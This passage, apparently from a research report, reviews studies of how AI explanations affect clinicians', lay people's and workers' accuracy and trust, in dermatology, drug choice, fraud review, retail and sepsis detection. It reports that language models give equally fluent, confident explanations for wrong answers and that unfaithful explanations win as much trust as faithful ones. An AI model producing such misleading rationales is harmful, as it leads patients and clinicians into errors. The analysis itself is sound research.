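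The wider evidence on trust is also mixed. A systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, summarised in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, found that clear, concise and clinically relevant explanations can increase clinicians' trust, while confusing or demanding ones can reduce it or have no effect.

An explanation doesn't have to be faithful to gain users' trust. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment in which users saw language models' answers one at a time and rated those with unfaithful explanations just as trustworthy as those with genuine ones. A company could therefore increase trust in its product with explanations that would fail every technical test of faithfulness.

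### When the model is wrong

If an experiment includes only correct advice, anything that makes people follow the advice will also make them more accurate. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only correct advice, a limitation the paper acknowledges. To detect over-reliance, researchers have to include cases that the model gets wrong.

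*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), later published in Nature Medicine, reports two experiments. In the first, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs of skin showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten of them. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Depending on their group, some also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can read images.

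With the AI's help, average accuracy rose from 69.7 to 75.8 per cent, mainly because people mistook fewer harmless moles for melanoma. Accuracy rose by about 11 percentage points on moles, which implies a gain of only about one point on melanomas, since each person saw equal numbers of both.

Explanation types that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. The last column of the table combines the two effects, using the AI's accuracy of 83.3 per cent.

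| What lay participants saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right (points) | Change when the AI was wrong (points) | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.7 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.4 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

In general, if the AI is right in a share *a* of cases,

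net change = a × (gain when right) − (1 − a) × (loss when wrong)

For example, out of 1,200 photographs, this AI would be right on 1,000 and wrong on 200. Written explanations would add 134 correct answers where the AI is right and remove 42 where it is wrong, a net gain of 92, or 7.7 per 100 photographs. Predictions alone would add 86 and remove 29, a net gain of 57, or 4.7 per 100.

Written explanations come out ahead here because the AI was usually right. Compared with predictions alone, they add another 4.8 points when it is right and cost another 6.5 when it is wrong. The two forms break even when

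4.8 × a = 6.5 × (1 − a)

which gives a = 6.5 / 11.3, or about 58 per cent. If the effects stayed the same, written explanations would be the better choice only for an AI more accurate than that.

But at 58 per cent accuracy, neither form of advice would make lay people more accurate than they are unaided. By the same calculation, advice with a written explanation helps them only if the AI is right more than 61 per cent of the time, and a prediction alone helps only if it is right more than 63 per cent of the time. So whenever this kind of advice helps lay people, written explanations should help them more on average than predictions alone.

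This conclusion assumes that people would be just as easily persuaded by a less accurate AI, although they might learn to distrust one that was often wrong. It also assumes that the differences between the forms are real. Xu and colleagues found no statistically clear difference in overall accuracy between the forms, but when the AI was wrong, written explanations reduced performance significantly more than predictions alone did.

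The third assumption is that every answer counts equally. Per 1,200 photographs, written explanations produce 48 more gains and 13 more losses than predictions alone. Predictions alone would be better if each loss mattered nearly four times as much as each gain, which is possible if most of the losses are missed melanomas and most of the gains are avoided visits to a doctor.

The written explanations were also unlikely to reveal the AI's mistakes. A separate image network made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V then wrote reasons for it. When the network mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V's explanation was that the two halves of the mole did not match. That sounds plausible to someone who doesn't know how much asymmetry is normal. When the AI was right, lay people benefited even from explanations that dermatologists had rated poor. Xu and colleagues note that their instructions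 to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, so more cautious wording might mislead fewer people.

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern among 257 students at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student chose between five drugs in 15 written cases, dividing 100 percentage points between the drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be right. They did so again after seeing advice from GPT-4o, and earned more for accurate probabilities. The AI was right in 73 per cent of cases, while the students alone had scored 62 per cent on a preliminary test.

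Compared with the same advice without explanations, explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 when it was wrong. Because the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, the net gain was 3.3 points (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9). By the same break-even calculation as before, explanations would help these students on average as long as the AI was right more than about 44 per cent of the time.

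Khanna and colleagues attribute the harm to GPT-4o's equally fluent explanations for right and wrong answers. Readers treat fluency as a sign of accuracy, as they might with a human colleague who hesitates when unsure. The students changed their probabilities as if explained advice had an 88 per cent chance of being right when it was right, and a 79 per cent chance when it was wrong. Explanations also made them more certain of their answers when the AI was wrong.

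Showing the AI's uncertainty did not protect students from being misled by its explanations. Some students saw a single recommendation, and others saw the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70 per cent for one drug and 30 for another. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 3.1 points with a single recommendation and by 6.6 with probabilities. Khanna and colleagues suggest that the probabilities left students unsure and the explanation then resolved their doubts in favour of the wrong answer. A hospital that displays both probabilities and explanations should therefore test them together.

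Khanna and colleagues conclude that laws should not require explanations for every output. They estimate that explaining all AI-assisted diagnoses worldwide would be worth $1.82 billion a year, compared with $2.59 billion if only less competent doctors saw explanations. These figures extrapolate from students at one hospital to an assumed 500 million diagnoses a year. The paper also describes the EU AI Act as a universal mandate for explanations, but Article 13 may not require one for each output, so the experiment is better evidence about how to design software than about the cost of existing law.

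### Whether other safeguards help

One argument for explanations is that they let clinicians notice when a model is biased. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this by giving clinicians vignettes of hospital patients with predictions from deliberately biased models. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, list the trial among those in which incorrect advice lowered diagnostic performance and explanations made no difference. If clinicians could reliably use explanations to detect a biased model, their diagnoses should have been more accurate with explanations than without.

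Training may not be enough to protect physicians from AI errors either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked on six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70 per cent did. The researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for one of the two groups, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

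Information about validation can also give false reassurance. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, Hussain (2024) showed physicians 12 invented cases of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, with results from a simulated clinical trial and predictions from a model. The physicians rated the model as more reliable after reading about its quality, but most could not describe how it had been validated. In surveys, doctors say validation matters more to them than explanation, yet they may be poor judges of it. That is an argument for leaving the assessment to regulators and hospital committees, which have more time and expertise.

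### Who is misled

In their second experiment, Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph without a short list to choose from. The physicians' first answer was right 11.5 per cent of the time without AI and about 33 per cent of the time with it. Predictions without explanations raised accuracy most, by about 26 percentage points, and written explanations raised it least, by about 18, though that difference could have been due to chance.

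Wrong predictions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the lead author thinks this is because a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it. A lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion.

A less flattering explanation may be that these physicians would have got few answers right without the advice, since wrong advice reduces accuracy only when it replaces a right answer. Even if every physician had followed every wrong prediction, accuracy would have dropped by roughly 11.5 points at most, assuming those cases were of average difficulty. The lay group's accuracy could have dropped much further because it was right about 70 per cent of the time.

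Xu and colleagues tried to allow for the difficulty of the task by giving it to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. This supports the idea that expertise protects against over-reliance on AI. However, part of the evidence depends on classifying participants as "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right. Each physician saw only two or three cases that the AI got wrong. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 11.5 per cent of the time would miss both of two such cases about 78 per cent of the time, and so could be classed as deferential. The same problem weakens the finding that deferential physicians had been less accurate without AI, because weaker physicians are more likely to miss those cases whether or not they defer.

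The more competent students in Khanna and colleagues' study had more to lose from explanations. Explanations added 9.9 points for students who knew little but were sure of themselves. They added only 3.6 points for competent students who had appropriate doubts, and subtracted 12.4 points for that group when the AI was wrong. A competent but cautious person often starts with the right answer and is open to changing it, so a persuasive mistake by the AI can do a lot of damage.

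Specialists can be misled too, particularly if a wrong answer seems to have evidence behind it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries, 43 of whom had finished specialist training. The physicians answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with the sources it cited. They judged whether each source supported the answer and could then change their own.

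Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent across 736 decisions, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When they disagreed with the system, their response depended heavily on whether they thought its sources supported its answer.

| Starting point | What the physician did | At least one source seemed to support the system's answer | No source seemed to support it |
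|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, system right | Switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, system wrong | Gave up the right answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Relying on the sources was reasonable. On the questions that three physicians rated, the system was right 93 per cent of the time when most of them found a supporting source, and 66 per cent of the time otherwise. Apparent support was therefore a useful sign that an answer was right, unlike the fluency of GPT-4o's reasons. But physicians are less vigilant when an answer appears to be supported, which is dangerous in the few cases where it is wrong.

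The table doesn't prove that the sources caused these changes, because every participant saw the sources and no comparison group received the same answers without them. Physicians who already found an answer convincing might also have been more inclined to see support for it, although they were told to judge the two separately. The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions, but they are a reason for caution about the large increase in trust that Adams and colleagues found with linked claims, since some of that trust could be in wrong recommendations.

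### How mixed the evidence is

Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI, each with at least 30 participants, and 19 of these studies examined explanations. The table shows how many studies measured how explanations affected performance or attitudes such as trust. Some studies appear in both rows.

| Outcome | Studies | Explanations raised it | No effect | Explanations lowered it |
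|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance with AI | 13 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Trust and similar attitudes | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Lower trust can be a good result. In two of the studies, clinicians trusted the AI less when it explained incorrect advice, which should make them less likely to follow it. But in three others, explanations did more harm to performance when the AI was wrong, because they persuaded clinicians to accept its mistakes. Counting studies this way also gives small and large ones equal weight, and a study that finds no effect may have had too few participants to detect one.

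A broader review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), is more favourable. It examined 140 studies, 53 of which looked at explanations or ways of communicating uncertainty. Of these 53, 38 found benefits such as better understanding or diagnostic accuracy, but 22 found that some formats increased mental effort or led to over-reliance, so some must have found both. The review grouped confidence scores with explanations, which makes it hard to tell how much of the benefit came from explanations alone.

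The studies also vary in quality. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it reviewed (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the AI's predictions, and to 88.5 per cent when they also saw a saliency map. The additional gain from the map was too small to distinguish from chance. As in the ultrasound study, the predictions accounted for most of the improvement.

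Studies probably disagree partly because their participants differed in expertise. Jackson and colleagues found that AI assistance helped experts and non-experts about equally in nine studies, non-experts more in six and experts more in two. Experts generally trusted AI less and followed it less often, which protected them from its mistakes but also made them miss some of its good advice. The effect of an explanation that increases acceptance therefore depends partly on whether the AI is more accurate than its user. If a specialist is more accurate than the model, accepting more of its advice is likely to do harm.

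Explanations may still help experts in doubtful cases. In one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, experts benefited from explanations when the AI was uncertain, but non-experts did not. Experts presumably know enough to check the reasons against the case. The result is consistent with earlier interviews, in which clinicians said they would open an explanation mainly when they disagreed with the model.

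The effect of an explanation also depends on the task. Of the 45 studies, 36 concerned diagnosis and 29 used images or video. A heat map can direct a radiologist to a lesion but adds little if she has already seen it. A doctor choosing a drug has to weigh the patient's history, test results and guidelines, so a written explanation can do more to inform or mislead her. Results from one kind of task may not apply to the other.

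Researchers also disagree about whether people should see the AI's advice before or after forming their own opinion. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first. When physicians saw the AI's prediction and a written explanation before giving their own diagnosis, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher. But the order made no clear difference to the final accuracy of either physicians or lay people. Another study, cited by Jackson and colleagues, found that clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's advice first. Seeing the advice first is likely to help if the AI is more accurate than the clinician and to hurt if it isn't.

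The form of an explanation affects what people think of it more consistently than it affects their decisions. In another of the eight studies with a low risk of bias, 118 participants who were not medical experts compared counterfactual images with LIME and another feature attribution method. They understood the counterfactuals better, trusted them more and were more satisfied with them. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which explanations of the particular case worked better than general information about the model. One measured performance and the other measured agreement with the AI. Two studies that compared different explanations of single cases found no difference in performance.

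Explanations could also slow people down, which might discourage routine use even if they improved decisions. Nicolson and colleagues found little sign of this. Participants spent an average of 17.2 seconds per image with predictions and 19.6 with explanations, a difference that could have been due to chance. Reading a written argument or opening several sources would probably take longer.

Few of these experiments can show what happens after the first encounter with a model. Only two of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review took place in real clinical settings, and only one followed how clinicians' use of AI changed over time. A doctor who sees a model's advice every day may learn which explanations to ignore, or may stop reading them. None of the 45 studies gave clinicians feedback on their performance, although Ahn and colleagues found that feedback affected reliance more than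 explanations did. Patient outcomes are also rare, and Strong and colleagues found them in only four of 26 studies of treatment decisions.

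## Studies of explanation in working organisations

In one of the few studies of people using models in their own jobs, staff at an American fashion company followed a model's advice more often when they couldn't see how it worked. Such studies are closer to routine use than vignette experiments are, but most cover a single organisation and few can isolate the effect of an explanation.

### Readable and unreadable stock recommendations

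DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues ran a field experiment at Tapestry, whose brands include Coach and Kate Spade, and reported it in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* (2022). Two models advised the company's allocators, who decide how many units of each product to send to each shop. The allocators made half of the decisions with each model, according to Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*.

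The readable model was a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, starting with the latest week, and a shop sold 10, 6 and 4 handbags. The recommendation is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.6, or about eight bags, which an allocator could check on paper. The unreadable model applied machine learning to 16 weeks of data, along with promotions and holidays, and allocators couldn't follow its calculation.

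When allocators felt very uncertain about demand, they accepted more recommendations from the unreadable model than from the readable one and made better decisions with it, although the two models performed about equally well. Overruling the readable model led to more empty shelves, fewer sales and lower revenue.

To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom were allocators. When the readable model recommended something surprising, allocators tried to work out where it had gone wrong, and often made up a story to justify overruling it. In the handbag example, an allocator might decide that last week's ten sales were a fluke and send five bags. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting", because the allocators understood the process less well than they thought.

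Users had nothing to troubleshoot in the unreadable model. They also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test it, which reassured them when they were unsure. The researchers call this "social proofing".

The experiment can't show how much of the difference was due to opacity, because the unreadable model also drew on more data and had the colleagues' backing. The researchers attribute the difference to the combination of opacity and peer involvement. A cleaner test would have had the same colleagues help develop both models. The experiment also didn't include an explanation tool, so it doesn't show what adding a SHAP chart to the unreadable model would do.

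Doctors may also troubleshoot a readable model too confidently, but they have better reasons to overrule one. An allocator knows little that would improve on a weighted average, whereas a doctor can examine the patient. The old pneumonia models rated patients with asthma as lower risk, and a doctor who rejected that would have been right. Doctors may also have to justify a decision to a patient or a court, while an allocator who sends a shop the wrong number of handbags loses the company some sales. The retail experiment is therefore good evidence that readability doesn't always increase acceptance, but weak evidence of how it would affect acceptance in a hospital.

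Acceptance can also change after a successful trial. The business school IESE describes software that recommended clearance prices to managers at the fashion chain Zara. In a pilot, managers who followed it raised clearance revenue by almost 6 per cent. After Zara introduced it worldwide, managers ignored the recommendations, sometimes more than half the time, and the more often they did so, the less they earned for the company. IESE attributes this to human biases rather than to the software's opacity.

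### Explanations for fraud analysts

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) isolated the effect of explanations much better. They worked with an online retailer whose model scores each order for fraud risk. The retailer automatically approves the 82 per cent of orders with the lowest scores and rejects the 3 per cent with the highest. Analysts review most of the rest, and can approve an order, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague.

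Three professional analysts reviewed past orders in seven conditions, with 500 orders in each. They saw the order data alone, the data with the model's score, or both with an explanation listing six features. Three explanation methods were real: LIME, a version of SHAP for decision trees, and a related method called TreeInterpreter. The other two were placebos, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of the order. The model was a random forest, so the study tested post-hoc explanations for a black box, but not for a deep network.

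The researchers measured how much revenue the analysts' mistakes would cost. They assumed that wrongly blocking a genuine order loses that sale half the time. It also carries a 10 per cent risk of losing future business worth three times the order, so the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times its value. Missing a fraud costs three times the value of the order. The share of revenue lost is therefore

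(0.8 × value of blocked genuine orders + 3 × value of missed frauds) / (4 × value of all genuine orders)

The denominator counts each genuine order at 4 times its value, to include the future business as well as the order. Suppose an analyst reviews 100 orders of $100 each, of which 15 are fraudulent. She blocks 10 genuine orders, which costs $800, and misses eight frauds, which costs $2,400, or three-quarters of the total loss of $3,200. The 85 genuine orders are worth $400 each, or $34,000 in total, so she loses 9.4 per cent of their value.

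| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time (seconds) | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Orders escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
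| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

The score made the analysts faster and more accurate, but it didn't clearly reduce lost revenue, because they became more accurate mainly by blocking fewer genuine orders and caught no more frauds. Much of the time saved came from escalating fewer orders, since the researchers counted each escalation as ten extra minutes.

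None of the real explanations clearly improved any measure of the analysts' decisions, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed them down. The placebos led to similar results. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model relied on the same signals as the analysts, so the explanations gave them more to read but no new information.

The analysts nevertheless felt more confident with the real explanations, saying they were sure of 36 per cent of their decisions with LIME and 24 per cent with the score alone. They were less confident with the placebos and rated the information in them much lower, so they could tell the difference. A company that only asked its staff about the explanations would probably have concluded that the explanations worked.

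The experiment is too small to rule out moderate effects. At a fraud rate of 15 per cent, each condition had only about 75 frauds, so the drop in frauds caught from 49 to 39 per cent with LIME amounts to about eight orders. The analysts also completed the data condition first, then the score and then the explanations, so practice may have affected the results. Amarasinghe and colleagues think the analysts had got better at ignoring explanations by the time they reached the placebos.

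An earlier experiment with the same analysts, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), was more favourable to explanations. The score made the analysts faster but much less accurate, and explanations restored much of the lost accuracy. But half of the orders were fraudulent, compared with 15 per cent in reality. Analysts couldn't escalate an order, and every mistake counted equally whatever the order was worth. When Amarasinghe and colleagues changed these features to match the real job, they found no benefit from explanations.

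Public agencies face a similar task when a model flags benefit claims and officials decide which to investigate. The fraud experiment suggests that an agency should test explanations with its own fraud rate and costs. Those costs would have to include the harm to a family whose payments stop by mistake, which is much harder to value in money than a lost sale.

In interviews afterwards, the analysts said the explanations had helped them decide where to look. They wanted to know how the highlighted features compared with their organisation's past decisions, and suggested using explanations to rearrange the screen so they wouldn't have to scan the whole order.

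### Three radiology departments with unexplained AI

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, followed 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital for ten months. They observed for more than 500 hours and recorded over 1,000 diagnoses. Three departments used AI tools to look for lung cancer, look for breast cancer and estimate the age of children's bones. All three tools used neural networks, had performed well in published tests and produced results without explanations.

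The radiologists made their own judgement before opening the AI's result. In every department, the two differed in most of the observed cases, and the radiologists became less certain because they couldn't tell why. But only those in the lung department regularly used the AI's results in their final diagnoses.

The lung tool drew a circle around each suspected nodule on a CT scan. The radiologists zoomed in on the circle, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and compared the spot with older scans. In one case, the tool marked three spots that a radiologist had not flagged. He examined them, rejected one and added the other two to his report. Another radiologist delayed a diagnosis when the tool was down, because it sometimes found things she had overlooked.

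The breast tool also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists usually dismissed the marks after a quick look. They each saw more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes per patient. Years of checking marks on harmless tissue had convinced most of them that the tool wasn't worth the time.

The bone-age tool gave a single figure, such as 11 years and 8 months. The radiologists worked in whole years, by comparing a hand X-ray with pictures in a textbook, and couldn't see how anyone could be so precise. When they disagreed with the tool, they could only look at the same X-ray and pictures again, and they rarely changed their minds.

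Opacity alone can't account for the difference between the departments, since none of the tools explained its output. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that it mattered whether the tool could reduce the radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how much other evidence they could examine. A CT scan has hundreds of images to check, while a bone-age case has one X-ray. The study covered only three departments, so it can't show which factor mattered most.

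It also can't show whether explanations would have changed anything in the other two departments. The algorithm behind the bone-age tool could produce saliency maps, but the hospital's version didn't display them. The radiologists trusted finger bones more than wrist bones and wondered which the tool was using. If a faithful map had highlighted the wrist, they might have had more reason to reject the result.

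The study also cannot show whether the radiologists were right to ignore the tools, because it lacked data on patients' long-term outcomes. One breast radiologist called a patient back for more images of an area the AI had not marked. A colleague then judged the area harmless, so following the AI might have spared the patient a second visit.

Lebovitz and colleagues expect explanations to make it easier for professionals to engage with AI, but not to guarantee that they will, because reading explanations also takes time. They limit their findings to decisions where mistakes have serious consequences and exclude supply chain logistics, which is a further reason not to combine their evidence with the retail results.

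### A sepsis alarm that gives no reasons

Sepsis Watch shows that a hospital can bring a deep network into routine care without explaining its outputs. In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe how Duke University's hospital introduced the system in its emergency department to detect sepsis, a severe reaction to infection. Most of these researchers helped build the system, so their account of its success isn't independent, although a separately funded anthropologist interviewed and observed the staff.

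A deep network calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every hour from vital signs, laboratory results and medical history. A nurse on the hospital's rapid response team monitors the risk estimates on a tablet and calls the emergency physician about any patient who is at high risk or already meets the criteria for sepsis. The physician decides whether to start treatment, and the nurse then tracks whether the patient receives each step.

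The developers had several reasons not to prioritise explanations. Experts disagree about how to define sepsis, and hospitals follow a standard treatment protocol whatever caused it. The developers also thought the available methods couldn't reliably show users how this kind of network gets from its inputs to its outputs.

Instead, the developers concentrated on showing that the network worked at Duke. They trained it on the hospital's own records and compared it with the scores and models that other hospitals used. Its AUC was 0.88 on past patients kept out of training and 0.94 on emergency visits from a later six-month period. Clinicians reviewed patient records to choose the alarm threshold. Four of the clinicians who had helped design the system then used it for three months before the launch.

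The team also gave staff a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, similar to a model card. The sheet includes warnings that the model "is not interpretable", that it gives no rationale for high scores, and that staff should not use the system in intensive care without further evaluation.

At the alarm threshold, only about one in five high-risk patients had sepsis, so a physician could expect about four false alarms in every five calls. These were easier to tolerate because a nurse had read the patient's full record before each call. Nurses had started this unplanned step so that they could answer physicians' questions. Physicians therefore heard medical reasons for suspecting sepsis, but these came from the nurse and the record rather than the network.

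Sendak and colleagues conclude that clinical decisions need explanations, although a model's outputs do not, and that turning outputs into decisions takes a lot of work. At Duke, nurses did part of this work.

An earlier alert at the same hospital had failed. It appeared more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86 per cent of the notifications. It was based on an early warning score, which is usually a simple sum of points for vital signs. If this one was, then a readable model failed at a hospital that later adopted a deep network. The new system also had a different workflow and much more support, so the comparison doesn't show that readability was a disadvantage.

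The single case at Duke shows that a deep network can enter routine use without explanations, but not whether explanations would have made adoption faster or the staff's decisions better. Duke had no comparison group with explanations, and a registered trial was still evaluating the system's clinical effect when Sendak and colleagues wrote.

### Switching explanations on and off

Some studies can't separate the effect of an explanation from that of the prediction it accompanies. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise one such study by the developers of SHAP, in which five anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen from records of past operations. The doctors did better with predictions and explanations than with neither. The study didn't test predictions alone, so the explanations may have added nothing.

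*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* describes a Danish pilot in which psychologists at an online clinic used synthetic patient records to try software that predicts which of four treatments suits a patient. They said three features helped them trust it: charts of the model's uncertainty, lists of the answers for and against each prediction, and totals that looked like familiar questionnaire scores. They would rely on it only for low-risk tasks, such as screening before an interview, and also wanted ongoing evaluation results. The pilot has a similar limitation, because all the psychologists saw the explanations. Their interviews show which features they liked, but not whether they would have used the software without them.

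Usage logs can understate how useful explanations are, and can even make them look harmful. Suppose a doctor opens explanations only in hard cases, and is right in 60 per cent of those cases and 90 per cent of the easy ones. If she would have been right in only 50 per cent of the hard cases without explanations, they helped her, even though the log shows lower accuracy when she opened them.

People may also deliberately avoid explanations. In an experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants played lenders who used an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. When explanations showed that the AI penalised women or borrowers who weren't white, participants were more likely to overrule it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. This avoidance faded when the explanations appeared purely financial.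 A bank that found few of its staff opening explanations could therefore wrongly conclude that the staff didn't need them.

A hospital could avoid most of these problems by giving every ward predictions from the same model but showing explanations on only half the wards, chosen at random. It could then compare how often doctors in the two groups followed correct and incorrect advice. Randomising wards would work better than randomising patients, because a doctor who learned something about the model from one patient's explanation would also apply it to patients assigned no explanation. The hospital would need many wards and a way to establish whether the advice was correct, which is expensive for rare diseases.

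### What staff relied on instead

Where staff accepted opaque models, they usually had another way to judge the advice or another reason to trust it. The lung radiologists checked the spot on the scan. Duke's nurses read the patient's record, and the hospital tested the network on its own patients. The fashion company's allocators relied on colleagues who had helped test the model.

These substitutes can cost more than an explanation tool. Duke took two and a half years to develop and introduce Sepsis Watch, and created a full-time post to work with clinical staff. It also built custom connections to its record system, which couldn't run the model. A small hospital could buy the same model but might not be able to afford the rest. That would be consistent with the lower use of predictive AI in small and independent hospitals.

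The substitutes also differ in how well they protect against a bad model. A radiologist who examines a marked spot can reject it if it is only a blood vessel. But an allocator who trusts a model because her colleagues helped to build it would probably trust a poor one for the same reason. Duke had safeguards against such misplaced trust. An outside board monitored safety, a committee of hospital leaders met monthly to review problems, and the clinical team set targets for improvement and discussed switching the system off if it missed them.
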